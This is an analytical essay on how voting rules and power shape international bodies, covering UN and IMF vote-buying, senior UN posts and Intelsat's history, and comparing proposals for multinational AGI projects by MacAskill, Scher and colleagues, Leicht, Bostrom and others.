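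*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) looked at the IMF more closely, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary Council members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, even after controls for economic and political circumstances and for differences between countries and years. There was also some evidence that their loans came with fewer conditions. Summarising earlier research, Dreher adds that Council members received more programmes from the World Bank, which lends for development.

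A government that wants to buy a vote has several reasons to do it through the IMF. Other shareholders pay most of the cost, the transaction looks like ordinary economic policy, and the IMF's Board can withhold loan instalments. Dreher and colleagues repeat a journalist's account that the IMF threatened Zimbabwe with new loan conditions in 1992 after Zimbabwe failed to support a resolution against Iraq, and that Zimbabwe then supported eleven such resolutions. This one account can't show how often such threats occur.

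A loan that coincides with a seat on the UN Security Council may also have another cause. Tanzania joined the Council for the first time in 1975 and entered its first IMF arrangement that year. An IMF spokesman attributed the loan largely to the oil crisis, which had hurt many poor oil importers. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that every study of IMF lending finds that economic conditions affect it. Their evidence therefore suggests that the IMF makes political exceptions but otherwise follows economic criteria, much as Stone would expect.

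Kuziemko and Werker's results for aid from UN agencies offer institutionalists some encouragement. On average, a country's UN aid rose by only 8% when it held a Council seat, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Officials from many countries have to cooperate to spend UN money, whereas the United States can direct its own aid budget. But in busy years UN aid rose by 53%, and the clearest increase, 63%, was in aid from UNICEF, the children's agency. Every head of UNICEF from 1947 until the study was American. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors earmark some contributions to UN agencies, so the United States may not have been spending other countries' money.

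Institutionalists can also argue that no one would pay for votes in a body that didn't matter. By one calculation, all ten temporary members together have less than 2% of the Council's formal voting power, because the five permanent members each have a veto. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the United States wants the temporary members' support anyway, as insurance and because a large majority makes its actions look more legitimate.

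This value may not protect the member's population, because the money goes to its government, which may spend it badly. Other countries also have to live with the decision the member helped to pass. In an AI agency, the leading state could offer chip export licences or computing time instead of aid. Giving every member an equal vote would not prevent these offers.

### Nationality in senior UN posts

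A state can also seek influence through the people who run an organisation. The UN's yearbooks from 1947 to 2007 list the holders of about 80 senior posts in its Secretariat each year. Relative to population, the best-represented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden has had about 0.1% of the world's population since 1950 but held 4.3% of the posts. China held about 1% of them on average.

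Sweden does much better than China, which simple realism would not predict. Wealth and diplomatic effort explain more of the pattern. A country's share of the UN budget, which closely follows the size of its economy, is a much better predictor of its share of posts than its population is. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This is a correlation, and a government that opens more embassies may also be increasing its influence in other ways.

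Counting posts also treats different jobs as similar. Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes how permanent members of the Security Council have kept control of particular departments. France has traditionally led peacekeeping, the United States political affairs, Russia counter-terrorism and Britain humanitarian affairs. Giving more weight to the most important posts doesn't change the pattern much, but a small state might reasonably prefer leading one of these departments to holding several lesser posts.

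The main objection is that a Swedish official may not serve Swedish interests. The UN Charter puts competence and integrity ahead of geographical balance, and other governments may choose Nordic officials because they trust them to be fair. Nationality is also an incomplete guide to an official's outlook, so Kharitonova and Bunina (2025) examined where senior staff across the UN system had studied as well as which countries they came from.

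The history of Americans in senior UN posts gives some support to Keohane's view that institutions can outlast the power behind them. Americans held more than 30% of these posts in the UN's early years, and their share fell until about 1980. Most of the posts they lost went to citizens of other rich democracies that had been American allies when the UN began. These countries' votes in the General Assembly have since moved away from those of the United States, so Washington can rely less on their nationals to share its views. Poorer states gained little from the change. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41% of the senior posts in 1965 and 45% in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18% to 13%.

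## Two answers for AI: let the leading powers hold control, or build without them

Many people who propose multinational AI bodies accept that a leading state won't submit to equal votes, but they disagree about what smaller states should do. Some would let the United States, alone or with China, control a shared body within written limits. Others would have the remaining states pool their money and build advanced AI themselves. Another proposal would leave development to companies and let other countries buy shares in them.

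### An American majority with limits

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives unusually exact terms for a body that its leader controls. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he describes "Intelsat for AGI", a joint AI project named after the satellite organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

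Nine states would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. China, the EU and companies worth more than $1 trillion could pay to join as ordinary members.

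Votes would be allocated by share of ownership. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would split 15%, or less than 2% each on average. Countries that stay outside but follow the project's rules would receive 10%. New members could buy the remaining 23%, though companies that bought shares would receive profits but no votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what limits to build into its behaviour, and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If the United States wanted to deploy a model that Canada, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands considered unsafe, those four could stop it. Together they would own only about 7.5% of the project if the eight smaller founders held equal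 stakes.

The smaller founders' protection depends on counting founders as well as votes. MacAskill's draft treaty, in an appendix to the same proposal, requires only two-thirds of the votes. If the founders were the only voters at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could make every major decision alone. Smaller founders would therefore have good reason to insist that the treaty count founders too.

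Members would promise not to train any model above a set size without the project's approval. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lost this status would also lose all AI-related trade.

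MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so a country outside the project would have no say in whether it was in good standing. Vietnam, for example, could join and follow rules made mostly in Washington, or stay out and obey the training limit anyway. As in Gruber's example, it could not keep the position it had before the project began.

MacAskill calls the founding group he proposes "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it because he thinks the likely alternative is a single country making all the decisions. He is tentative about the whole plan and expects many of its details to be wrong.

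### Vetoes for Washington and Beijing

Other researchers would use the leaders' power to stop a technology rather than build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would set up something close to an inspection agency.

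An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the agency's director-general and approve inspections of suspected violations. At first it would have only two members, the United States and China. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions made by the technical staff. Only Council members would fund the regular budget, so other countries would have no contributions to withhold.

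The Council could invite other countries of its choice to its discussions and show them secret information. The agreement would ban training above a limit of about a quarter of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training runs that use between one-hundredth of that limit and the limit itself would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If researchers in Brazil wanted to train a mid-sized Portuguese-language model, either inspector could refuse.

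The two vetoes would give smaller countries some indirect protection. Washington might block a rule that harmed South Korea, and Beijing might do the same for Pakistan. But this protection would disappear whenever the two powers agreed. They could relax the limits for everyone, or approve exceptions that suited them both, and no other country could stop them.

However, the agreement would restrict the two leaders far more than countries that train no large models. Malawi, for example, would give up almost nothing and would face less danger from other states' AI. It would benefit mostly from the halt itself and very little from any influence over the body that enforces it.

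Scher and colleagues propose such a small Council because American and Chinese participation is essential and because fewer members can change the rules faster when the technology changes. They expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because of its lithography machines, but most countries would not.

An earlier plan was, in principle, more inclusive. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They called it "exclusive" because of this monopoly, but wanted every country to be able to join and share benefits such as medical discoveries. They suggested Singapore as a possible site because it had good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

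The MAGIC proposal gives no voting rules and sets aside whether governments would agree to it. Under the proposal, security might also restrict the most sensitive research to a few participants. A country that joined on these terms would give up its own advanced AI programme without knowing who would control the only one left. The two later proposals specify who would be in control, but their answer is unwelcome to most countries.

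### What would hold the leader to its promises?

Both later proposals rest on the argument that a body can't protect anyone from a leading state that refuses to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he puts political feasibility first among his requirements.

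The obvious objection is that a state with 52% of the votes, half the data centres and most of the technology doesn't need the other members. Stone would also expect a leading state to bypass the rules when a decision is major.

Forethought's proposal includes physical safeguards against this. Leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use the models. An American government that seized the data centres might then be unable to use them.

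MacAskill also thinks the United States would have reasons to keep its partners. These countries would share the costs and help secure its supply of chips. Their researchers might refuse to work on AGI if the United States alone would control it. He wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, because together they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project.

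He admits that such threats seem unlikely today. He expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave them powerless. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what the project did.

The bargain offers smaller states little. Weak threats may win them a limited veto, but they would need stronger ones to win an equal say or guaranteed access. A belief that AGI is close could also make Washington more eager to build it alone.

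The shutdown switches are useful in fewer situations than a vote. A founder that used them would cut off its own hospitals and companies along with everyone else's, so the switches might deter an American takeover but would be useless in a dispute over prices or waiting times. The founders would still be better protected than under a project that the United States ran alone. Whether they would be better protected than in a coalition of smaller states depends on whether such a coalition could build anything comparable.

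### A European laboratory and a middle-power club

The Centre for Future Generations has the most detailed plan for a body without either leading power. The founders of its "CERN for AI" would be the EU states, their partners in the European Economic Area, and a few trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Companies could help pay for the laboratory and advise it, but governments would control it.

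Each country would send one political representative to a governing board. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about expanding or releasing models. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, might have a tie-breaking seat. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was serving its mission and the other on the safety of larger or more widely available models.

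The Centre wants politicians on the board because it thinks a supposedly neutral board would invite hidden influence. It also fears that governments would favour projects that help their own industries, so it would give the executive director control of daily operations. These rules would put more of the bargaining on record, but a minister could still privately pressure a director whom the minister's government can help to dismiss.

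Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and receive votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive research and cloud-based products. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of the founders as well as of all full members. A country that joined later might therefore pay as much as a founder but have less power to block a change.

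To save time, the Centre would create the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership under EU law. The EU's supercomputing partnership, which has this form, began operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty could take years. But EU governments adopt and amend the regulation that establishes such a partnership. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be full members of the laboratory, yet they would have no vote on that regulation.

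ECFR suggests a looser club, also led by the EU. Partners could use the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", a €20 billion programme of large computing centres, in return for paying a reasonable amount and sharing their own machines. Together they would look for cheaper ways to develop advanced AI, and they would offer countries in the Global South an alternative to American and Chinese systems.

ECFR proposes no voting rules for the club. The EU would have the strongest position because it would own the main shared facilities. Britain could withdraw its computers if it fell out with the EU, but it would probably lose access to more computing power than it took back.

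### An attempt to match the American companies

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks most such plans are too small. He argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that countries without their own frontier models will by default suffer AI's risks and miss most of its benefits. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out what a serious attempt to build those models would involve. He wrote it after Washington restricted Claude Fable 5. He thinks the restrictions harmed American allies as an unplanned side effect of domestic policy.

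Leicht expects some people to read the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd. He still considers deals for access to American AI the best option, provided other countries can make the United States depend on them in return. In *Import Imperatives*, he also warns that building frontier models at all costs could waste money and time on an unprofitable part of the industry.

The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later rather than at the start, because Leicht doubts they would reliably risk their security ties with Washington. The members would own a company modelled on today's leading AI developers, with about seven highly paid founders in charge. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank to carry information and warnings between the company and the government. Other countries could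 pay for guaranteed access one level below that of the members, but would not have full votes.

Leicht worries that the United States would break up the coalition with separate offers. It might, for example, promise Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, the members would commit most of their money, staff and facilities in advance, in a form they couldn't take back if they left.

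This commitment would keep the coalition together but weaken its smaller members. Before it pays, Australia can refuse to join unless it is guaranteed computing time. After it pays, its departure would hurt the others much less, so it would need to secure its voting and access rights before the first payment.

### Who would dominate the coalition?

Leaving out the United States and China would not make the remaining members equal. The EU's economy is about five times as large as Canada's and Australia's combined. If each member of Leicht's coalition paid in proportion to its output, the EU would provide more than 80% of the money, well above the 52% share MacAskill gives the United States.

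However, the EU's 27 member states often disagree with one another, so Canada could look for allies among them. Germany produces about a quarter of the EU's economic output and France about a sixth. In the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, votes based on investment would favour both countries, although neither would have a majority alone.

Some members would also have more influence than their payments alone would give them. Leicht's project would need about 3 million advanced chips designed by the American company Nvidia, so Washington could try to stop it by banning the sales. He proposes that the coalition respond by withholding lithography machines and other supplies that American AI needs. That threat would not be credible without the Netherlands, so Dutch ministers could demand much more than Portuguese ministers in return for staying.

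Even so, Portugal might have more protection in this coalition than in a body led by the United States. Leicht argues that no single middle power could pay for the project, so Germany and France could not credibly threaten to carry on alone. Both also need Portugal's cooperation on other EU business. Canada and Australia are outside the EU, so they would have less of this second protection.

### Whether the money is enough

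The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. At that rate, they would spend the laboratory's three-year budget in about three weeks.

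The estimate dates from 2024. In its 2025 blueprint, the Centre argued that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively few resources, had given newcomers an opening. Leicht replies that the low figures often given for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out the computing developers need for experiments and for their own AI coding tools. The Centre's budget could pay for much research into making AI trustworthy, but it is far too small to build and maintain a frontier model by current methods.

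Leicht estimates that a frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Chips and data centres would take $275 billion to $300 billion of the total, and staff about $65 billion. He calls these figures informed guesses and bases them on the computing power that one major American AI company already plans to add. The five American companies spend more than five times as much each year, but Leicht considers that comparison misleading because they also need computers to serve billions of customers.

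In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht says he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a coalition that spent two years negotiating its voting rules would have to pay about $900 billion.

The coalition's existing AI companies would not save it much. A funding round led by ASML valued the French developer Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI companies, at $14 billion, according to Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026). Leicht would have the coalition spend about $25 billion to buy roughly half of the sector for its staff and technology. But he thinks top researchers would refuse to join a project that looked like a continuation of companies that had fallen behind.

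A project that ended up a year behind the leaders might still be useful, because its models could keep a hospital's systems running if Washington cut off access to American ones. But they would probably not win concessions from Washington. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* argues that a capability many others also have adds no bargaining power.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes a first step that would cost far less than $500 billion. Middle powers would form a coalition and use their positions in the chip supply chain to bargain for access to American models. The coalition resembles the one MacAskill wants smaller democracies to form before they approach Washington. But if the middle powers threatened to withhold lithography machines to protect their own project's chip supply, they would have little leverage left to bargain for American models.

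### Buying shares in AI companies

Countries could also seek influence without creating a new organisation. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. One country's investors might own up to 20% of a company. The government of the country where the company is based, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares. In the preamble to a later version, Bostrom says that the present situation partly approximates this model and that he is offering the model for comparison, without strong conviction.

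The protection comes from property law, which is older and better tested than any new AI treaty. A rule against seizing shares would protect a Portuguese pension fund because it would also protect wealthy Americans with influence in Washington, who would have their own reasons to oppose nationalisation.

A share of the profits need not bring an equal share of the votes. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. Suppose a company issues 900,000 ordinary shares and gives its founders 1,000 special ones. The founders would own about 0.1% of the shares but have 1,000,000 of the 1,900,000 votes. A foreign government that bought 180,000 ordinary shares would own about a fifth of the company but have about 9% of the votes. It couldn't outvote the founders even with every other investor's support. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes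 to be widely spread, but he allows for such special shares.

Even when every share carries one vote, a minority shareholder can stop very little. It can vote on directors, collect dividends and sell its shares. Bostrom notes that if the company has a legal duty to serve the public as well as make a profit, a foreign government could sue it in an American court for neglecting that duty. But a shareholder with 20% of the votes could block a resolution by itself only if the company's rules required a majority of more than 80%.

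Shareholders also cannot stop the host government from restricting the company. Bostrom's proposal would leave the United States free to ban unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models. Owning shares gives investors no special right to use what the company makes. In June 2026, a foreign investor in Anthropic would have lost access to Claude Fable 5 along with other foreign customers.

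Other governments would keep some powers that don't depend on owning shares. They could regulate AI products in their own markets, put diplomatic pressure on Washington and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. These powers would most benefit countries with large markets or many data centres. For a poor country, even a small shareholding would be expensive, since 1% of a company worth $1 trillion costs $10 billion, close to Malawi's annual output.

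Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he compares this with the alternative of an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For the state project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

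The comparison is a fair measure of who would receive the profits but a less convincing measure of influence, because special voting shares could leave control with a few founders no matter how widely the company distributed its ordinary shares.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can block | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The United States on ordinary matters; two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders on major ones | The United States on any matter; any four founders on major ones | Profits and paid access if they obey the training limit; no AI trade if they don't |
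| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, by consensus | Either of the two | Parties outside the Council keep existing, safe uses of AI; states that don't join lose access to AI chips |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Not specified | Not specified | Open membership and shared benefits for those that join; export controls on chips for those that don't |
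| European CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | A board of member states, with votes partly based on investment | A large enough minority of members or founders on strategic matters | Partial membership, or a place in selected programmes |
| Middle-power club (ECFR) | Not specified; the EU would own the main facilities | Not specified | An alternative to American and Chinese AI for countries in the Global South |
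| Frontier project (Leicht) | The company's leaders on technical matters; member governments on policy, with no detailed voting rules | The United States, from outside, if it can stop chip sales | Paid access one level below that of members, without full votes |
| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Company boards and voting shareholders, within the host country's laws | The host government; shareholders with enough votes | Countries without shares can still regulate AI products in their own markets |

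## Do voting rules protect smaller members? The case of Intelsat

MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project borrows much of its voting system from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. From 1964 to 1973 the United States held more than half of Intelsat's votes, but it needed its partners' support for the most important decisions. The partners' influence depended on more than how many votes they had, because an American company prepared the budgets and technical proposals they voted on.

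### Who wrote the rules

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success and a way to win influence in developing countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the likely alternative to Intelsat was a private network run by AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator.

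Developing countries were therefore among the intended customers, but American officials decided to keep them out of the negotiations, along with the United Nations. They made this decision within a month of Congress passing the law behind the project in August 1962. They feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. They also wanted weighted voting that would preserve American control, and they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country.

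The officials expected the most resistance from European governments, which wanted to protect the cable and radio networks that linked them to their colonies. The officials preferred to deal with these governments directly, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The Soviet Union agreed to separate talks with the Americans in February 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended waiting until June. By then, he wrote, negotiations with the Europeans should be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal" (document printed in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*).

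When the two sides met in Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to an American majority based on telephone traffic. They also warned that Intelsat's governing committee could impose onerous terms on countries too poor to join at the start. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Americans replied that the agreements and US law ruled this out. They added that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

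The Europeans did better because they negotiated together. The American company that was to run the system wanted to deal with each government separately, and in March 1964 Chayes proposed separate talks. A note to Chayes's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* records that Ambassador Ortona, writing for the European governments, answered that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans gave way. According to Pelton's *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, it was this coalition that insisted on an international organisation.

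European governments obtained part-ownership of Intelsat and votes in it by staying united. Otherwise, they might have ended up as customers. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) noted that renting channels to them would be simpler and would keep the most managerial control in the United States. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so their outside option was weak.

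Smaller countries could also influence the project before they signed. In the spring of 1964 the US Defense Department hoped to reserve half the system for military use. Sweden and Austria reportedly replied that they could not take part on those terms, and the Europeans as a group considered the idea politically impossible. A senior congressman and some of the president's advisers objected too, and the American military eventually built its own satellites. Austria's objection may not have been decisive, but it probably had more influence than the 0.2% of the votes Austria later received.

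### The votes

Intelsat's first treaty created a governing committee on which each member's votes equalled its share of the costs. The treaty's list of shares, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61.0%. Fifteen European members together had 30.5%, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

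The negotiators based these shares on expected telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii increased the US share.

Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1%, but the treaty gives 61.0%, which fits its other rules better. Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17% of the votes in total, and every founder's share would shrink proportionally to make room. The United States would therefore keep at least 83% of its original share. That guaranteed it 50.6% of the votes if it started with 61.0%, whereas it could have dropped to 49.9% and lost its majority if it started with 60.1%.

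A member needed 1.5% of the votes for a seat of its own on the committee. Only nine of the 19 founders had that much. The Netherlands, with 1.0%, had to share a representative with other members or go without.

Ordinary questions, such as whether to approve a ground station, needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision required the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. They included budgets, prices, the type of satellite, large contracts and the terms on which new countries could join. Under the original shares, these decisions needed 73.5% of the votes.

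The treaty relaxed this rule for the first satellites and the first worldwide coverage. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on the type of satellite for worldwide coverage, or on a budget item, contract or launch needed for these early goals, the largest member, the United States, needed only 8.5 points from others. That reduced the threshold to 69.5%, exactly the combined vote of the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could delay an early decision for two months but could not block it if those three countries sided with the United States.

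The quorum (the attendance needed for a valid meeting) used the same margin of 8.5 points, so if Canada, Australia and Japan attended, the Europeans could not halt the committee's work by staying away.

### What the votes were worth

A *voting power index* measures how often a member's votes decide the result. The Banzhaf index is based on every group of members that has enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a group if the others could not pass the proposal without it. A member's index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

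Suppose Intelsat's founders voted as three blocs: the United States with 61.0%, Europe with 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan with 8.5%. At the 73.5% threshold, a proposal passes only if the United States and Europe both support it, and the third bloc's vote never changes the result. The United States and Europe therefore each have half the voting power, although the United States has twice as many votes. Canada, Australia and Japan have no voting power, even though they pay 8.5% of the costs.

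At the 69.5% threshold, the United States can also pass a proposal with only the third bloc, so three different groups could succeed. The United States is critical in all three. Europe and the third bloc are each critical only as the United States' sole partner, because when all three blocs agree, either Europe or the third bloc could leave without changing the result. The United States is therefore critical three times and the other blocs once each, so it has three-fifths of the power and they have one-fifth each.

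| Type of decision | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major decision (73.5% of votes) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Early decision after 60 days (69.5%) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Ordinary decision (simple majority) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With Forethought's 60.1% for the United States and about 31.4% for Europe, the two thresholds become 72.6% and 68.6%, but every fraction in the table stays the same.

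Treating Europe as one bloc simplifies the picture and overstates the power of the smaller European members. If Canada, Australia and Japan supported an American proposal, the United States needed only four more points for a major decision. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply them alone, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. The United States could also reach the threshold with only Britain, Canada and Australia, without any votes from continental Europe. Europe therefore had equal power on major decisions only while its members voted together. In 1964 they seemed united, and a British official told the Americans that Britain and France agreed on every point.

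New members also weakened Europe's position. Suppose countries that joined later took their full 17% and voted together. The founders' shares would shrink to about 50.6% for the United States, 25.3% for Europe, and 7.1% for Canada, Australia and Japan together. A major decision would need 63.1% of the votes, which the United States could reach with either Europe or the newcomers. The American index would rise from one-half to three-fifths, even though the American vote share had fallen by more than ten points. Europe's index would fall to one-fifth, the same as the newcomers'.

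This is an extreme case, since Brazil, India and Kuwait had no particular reason to vote alike. But it shows why a leading state might welcome a larger membership, because every country that joins is another possible partner and the leader needs only a few.

MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes. Under a simple majority, its power index would be 1 and every other member's would be zero, however the others divided the remaining 48%. A country that increased its stake from 2% to 20% would pay ten times as much but gain no power over ordinary questions.

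The list of major decisions therefore matters to the smaller members at least as much as the percentages. Intelsat's treaty included the general technical standards for ground stations on that list, but not the approval of individual stations.

### A company as both member and manager

The American votes belonged to the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company created under the 1962 law. Telephone and telegraph carriers chose six of its 15 directors, public shareholders chose six, and the US president appointed three. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964.

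The treaty allowed each government to appoint either a public body or a company to hold its share. It also made COMSAT the manager of the system, under the committee's general supervision. COMSAT, which cast 61% of the votes, therefore also designed and operated the satellites, and the other members helped pay its fee. Pelton, who worked for COMSAT in the later 1960s, recalls that one of its vice-presidents, John Johnson, also chaired the committee.

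As manager, COMSAT drew up the annual budget, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated bids from manufacturers. The committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000, but its members relied heavily on COMSAT's analysis. They had some protection, because COMSAT had to give any representative the information needed to do the job, and other members could nominate technicians to help assess designs. But COMSAT had to agree to each technician the committee chose.

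The other members had no say over the first satellite, because COMSAT ordered it from the American firm Hughes Aircraft before the treaty existed. The treaty required the committee to honour COMSAT's earlier contracts and the members to share the costs. A country that joins a project after the leader has begun may find that the leader has already made the most expensive choices.

COMSAT's position did not by itself amount to capture. The treaty required it to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among member countries only when bids were equally good. Intelsat bought its satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes and TRW, while European firms won contracts for ground stations and satellite parts. French ministers might reasonably have complained, but a country with no space industry, such as Sudan, benefited from buying the cheapest satellites that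 worked.

### Unanimous decisions

According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously under the first treaty. The treaty required members to seek unanimity before they voted. Members also all wanted satellites that worked at a price their telephone users would pay, so they may simply have agreed on many technical questions.

But the voting rules could also produce unanimous decisions among members who disagreed. Suppose the United States preferred one type of satellite and the Europeans preferred another. If Canada, Australia and Japan would accept the American choice, the United States could adopt it after 60 days even if the Europeans opposed it. Opposition would only delay the choice, so the Europeans might support it on the first day in return for a subcontract. The minutes would record a unanimous decision, although the 60-day rule had determined the outcome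 without anyone using it.

The United States had to anticipate opposition too. The 60-day rule did not apply to satellite charges, so the Europeans could block a price increase indefinitely if they voted together. COMSAT would have had good reason to drop an increase that they were sure to reject. Nobody would then vote against the revised proposal, so an outsider reading the minutes could easily miss the Europeans' successes as well as their defeats.

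A count of unanimous votes therefore can't show whether the two sides agreed or one deferred to the other. Earlier drafts and private letters would be better evidence, since they could show who changed position before the meeting. On ordinary questions, where the United States could win alone, it had much less need to compromise.

When the members could rewrite the treaty, they kept Intelsat but took away both the American majority and COMSAT's role as manager. This suggests that they were less content than their unanimous record made them look. It doesn't prove that the earlier votes hid serious disputes, because a government could be satisfied with every decision and still dislike depending on a foreign company.

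### Why the United States gave up its majority

The United States had promised in 1964 to negotiate a permanent agreement. American officials saw the promise as a concession they had to make for early control, since they expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the later organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the first one. They wrote in the State Department's position paper that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years.

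The treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The conference opened that February. The delegates met over two years, worked on a compromise that Japan and Australia had proposed, and agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973.

The new agreement limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its position as manager, although the transition lasted until 1979. The agreement also set out a procedure for approving separate regional satellites, which the United States had wanted to prohibit. Each country had one vote in a new Assembly.

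The 40% limit alone might have changed little. The new Board of Governors could approve important proposals with two-thirds of the votes. If the United States held 40%, Europe 30% and all other members 30%, the United States could reach two-thirds with either of the other two, but Europe and the others together would have only 60%. The American index would be three-fifths, the same as under the old 60-day rule.

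The 40% limit had left the American veto in place, but a second voting rule removed it. The Board could also pass a proposal if all but three of its governors agreed, regardless of how many votes they held. Europe and the others could now pass a proposal together against American opposition. In the invented example, any two of the three blocs could win, so each would have one-third of the power.

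Informal influence survived the change. In a January 1971 letter to COMSAT's president, the senior American diplomat U. Alexis Johnson considered whether the new Assembly might approve a regional satellite that Washington thought would seriously harm Intelsat. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of two-thirds of the countries doing so (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, 1971). The United States would have only one vote in the Assembly, so Johnson must have expected other governments to follow its lead or share its concerns.

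The same letter shows how close COMSAT was to the government meant to oversee it. The company had objected to an earlier American offer to launch European satellites, and Johnson's reply set out a stricter reading of the Assembly's rules. In a covering note, he told COMSAT's president that he had used, with slight revisions, language the company had supplied the day before.

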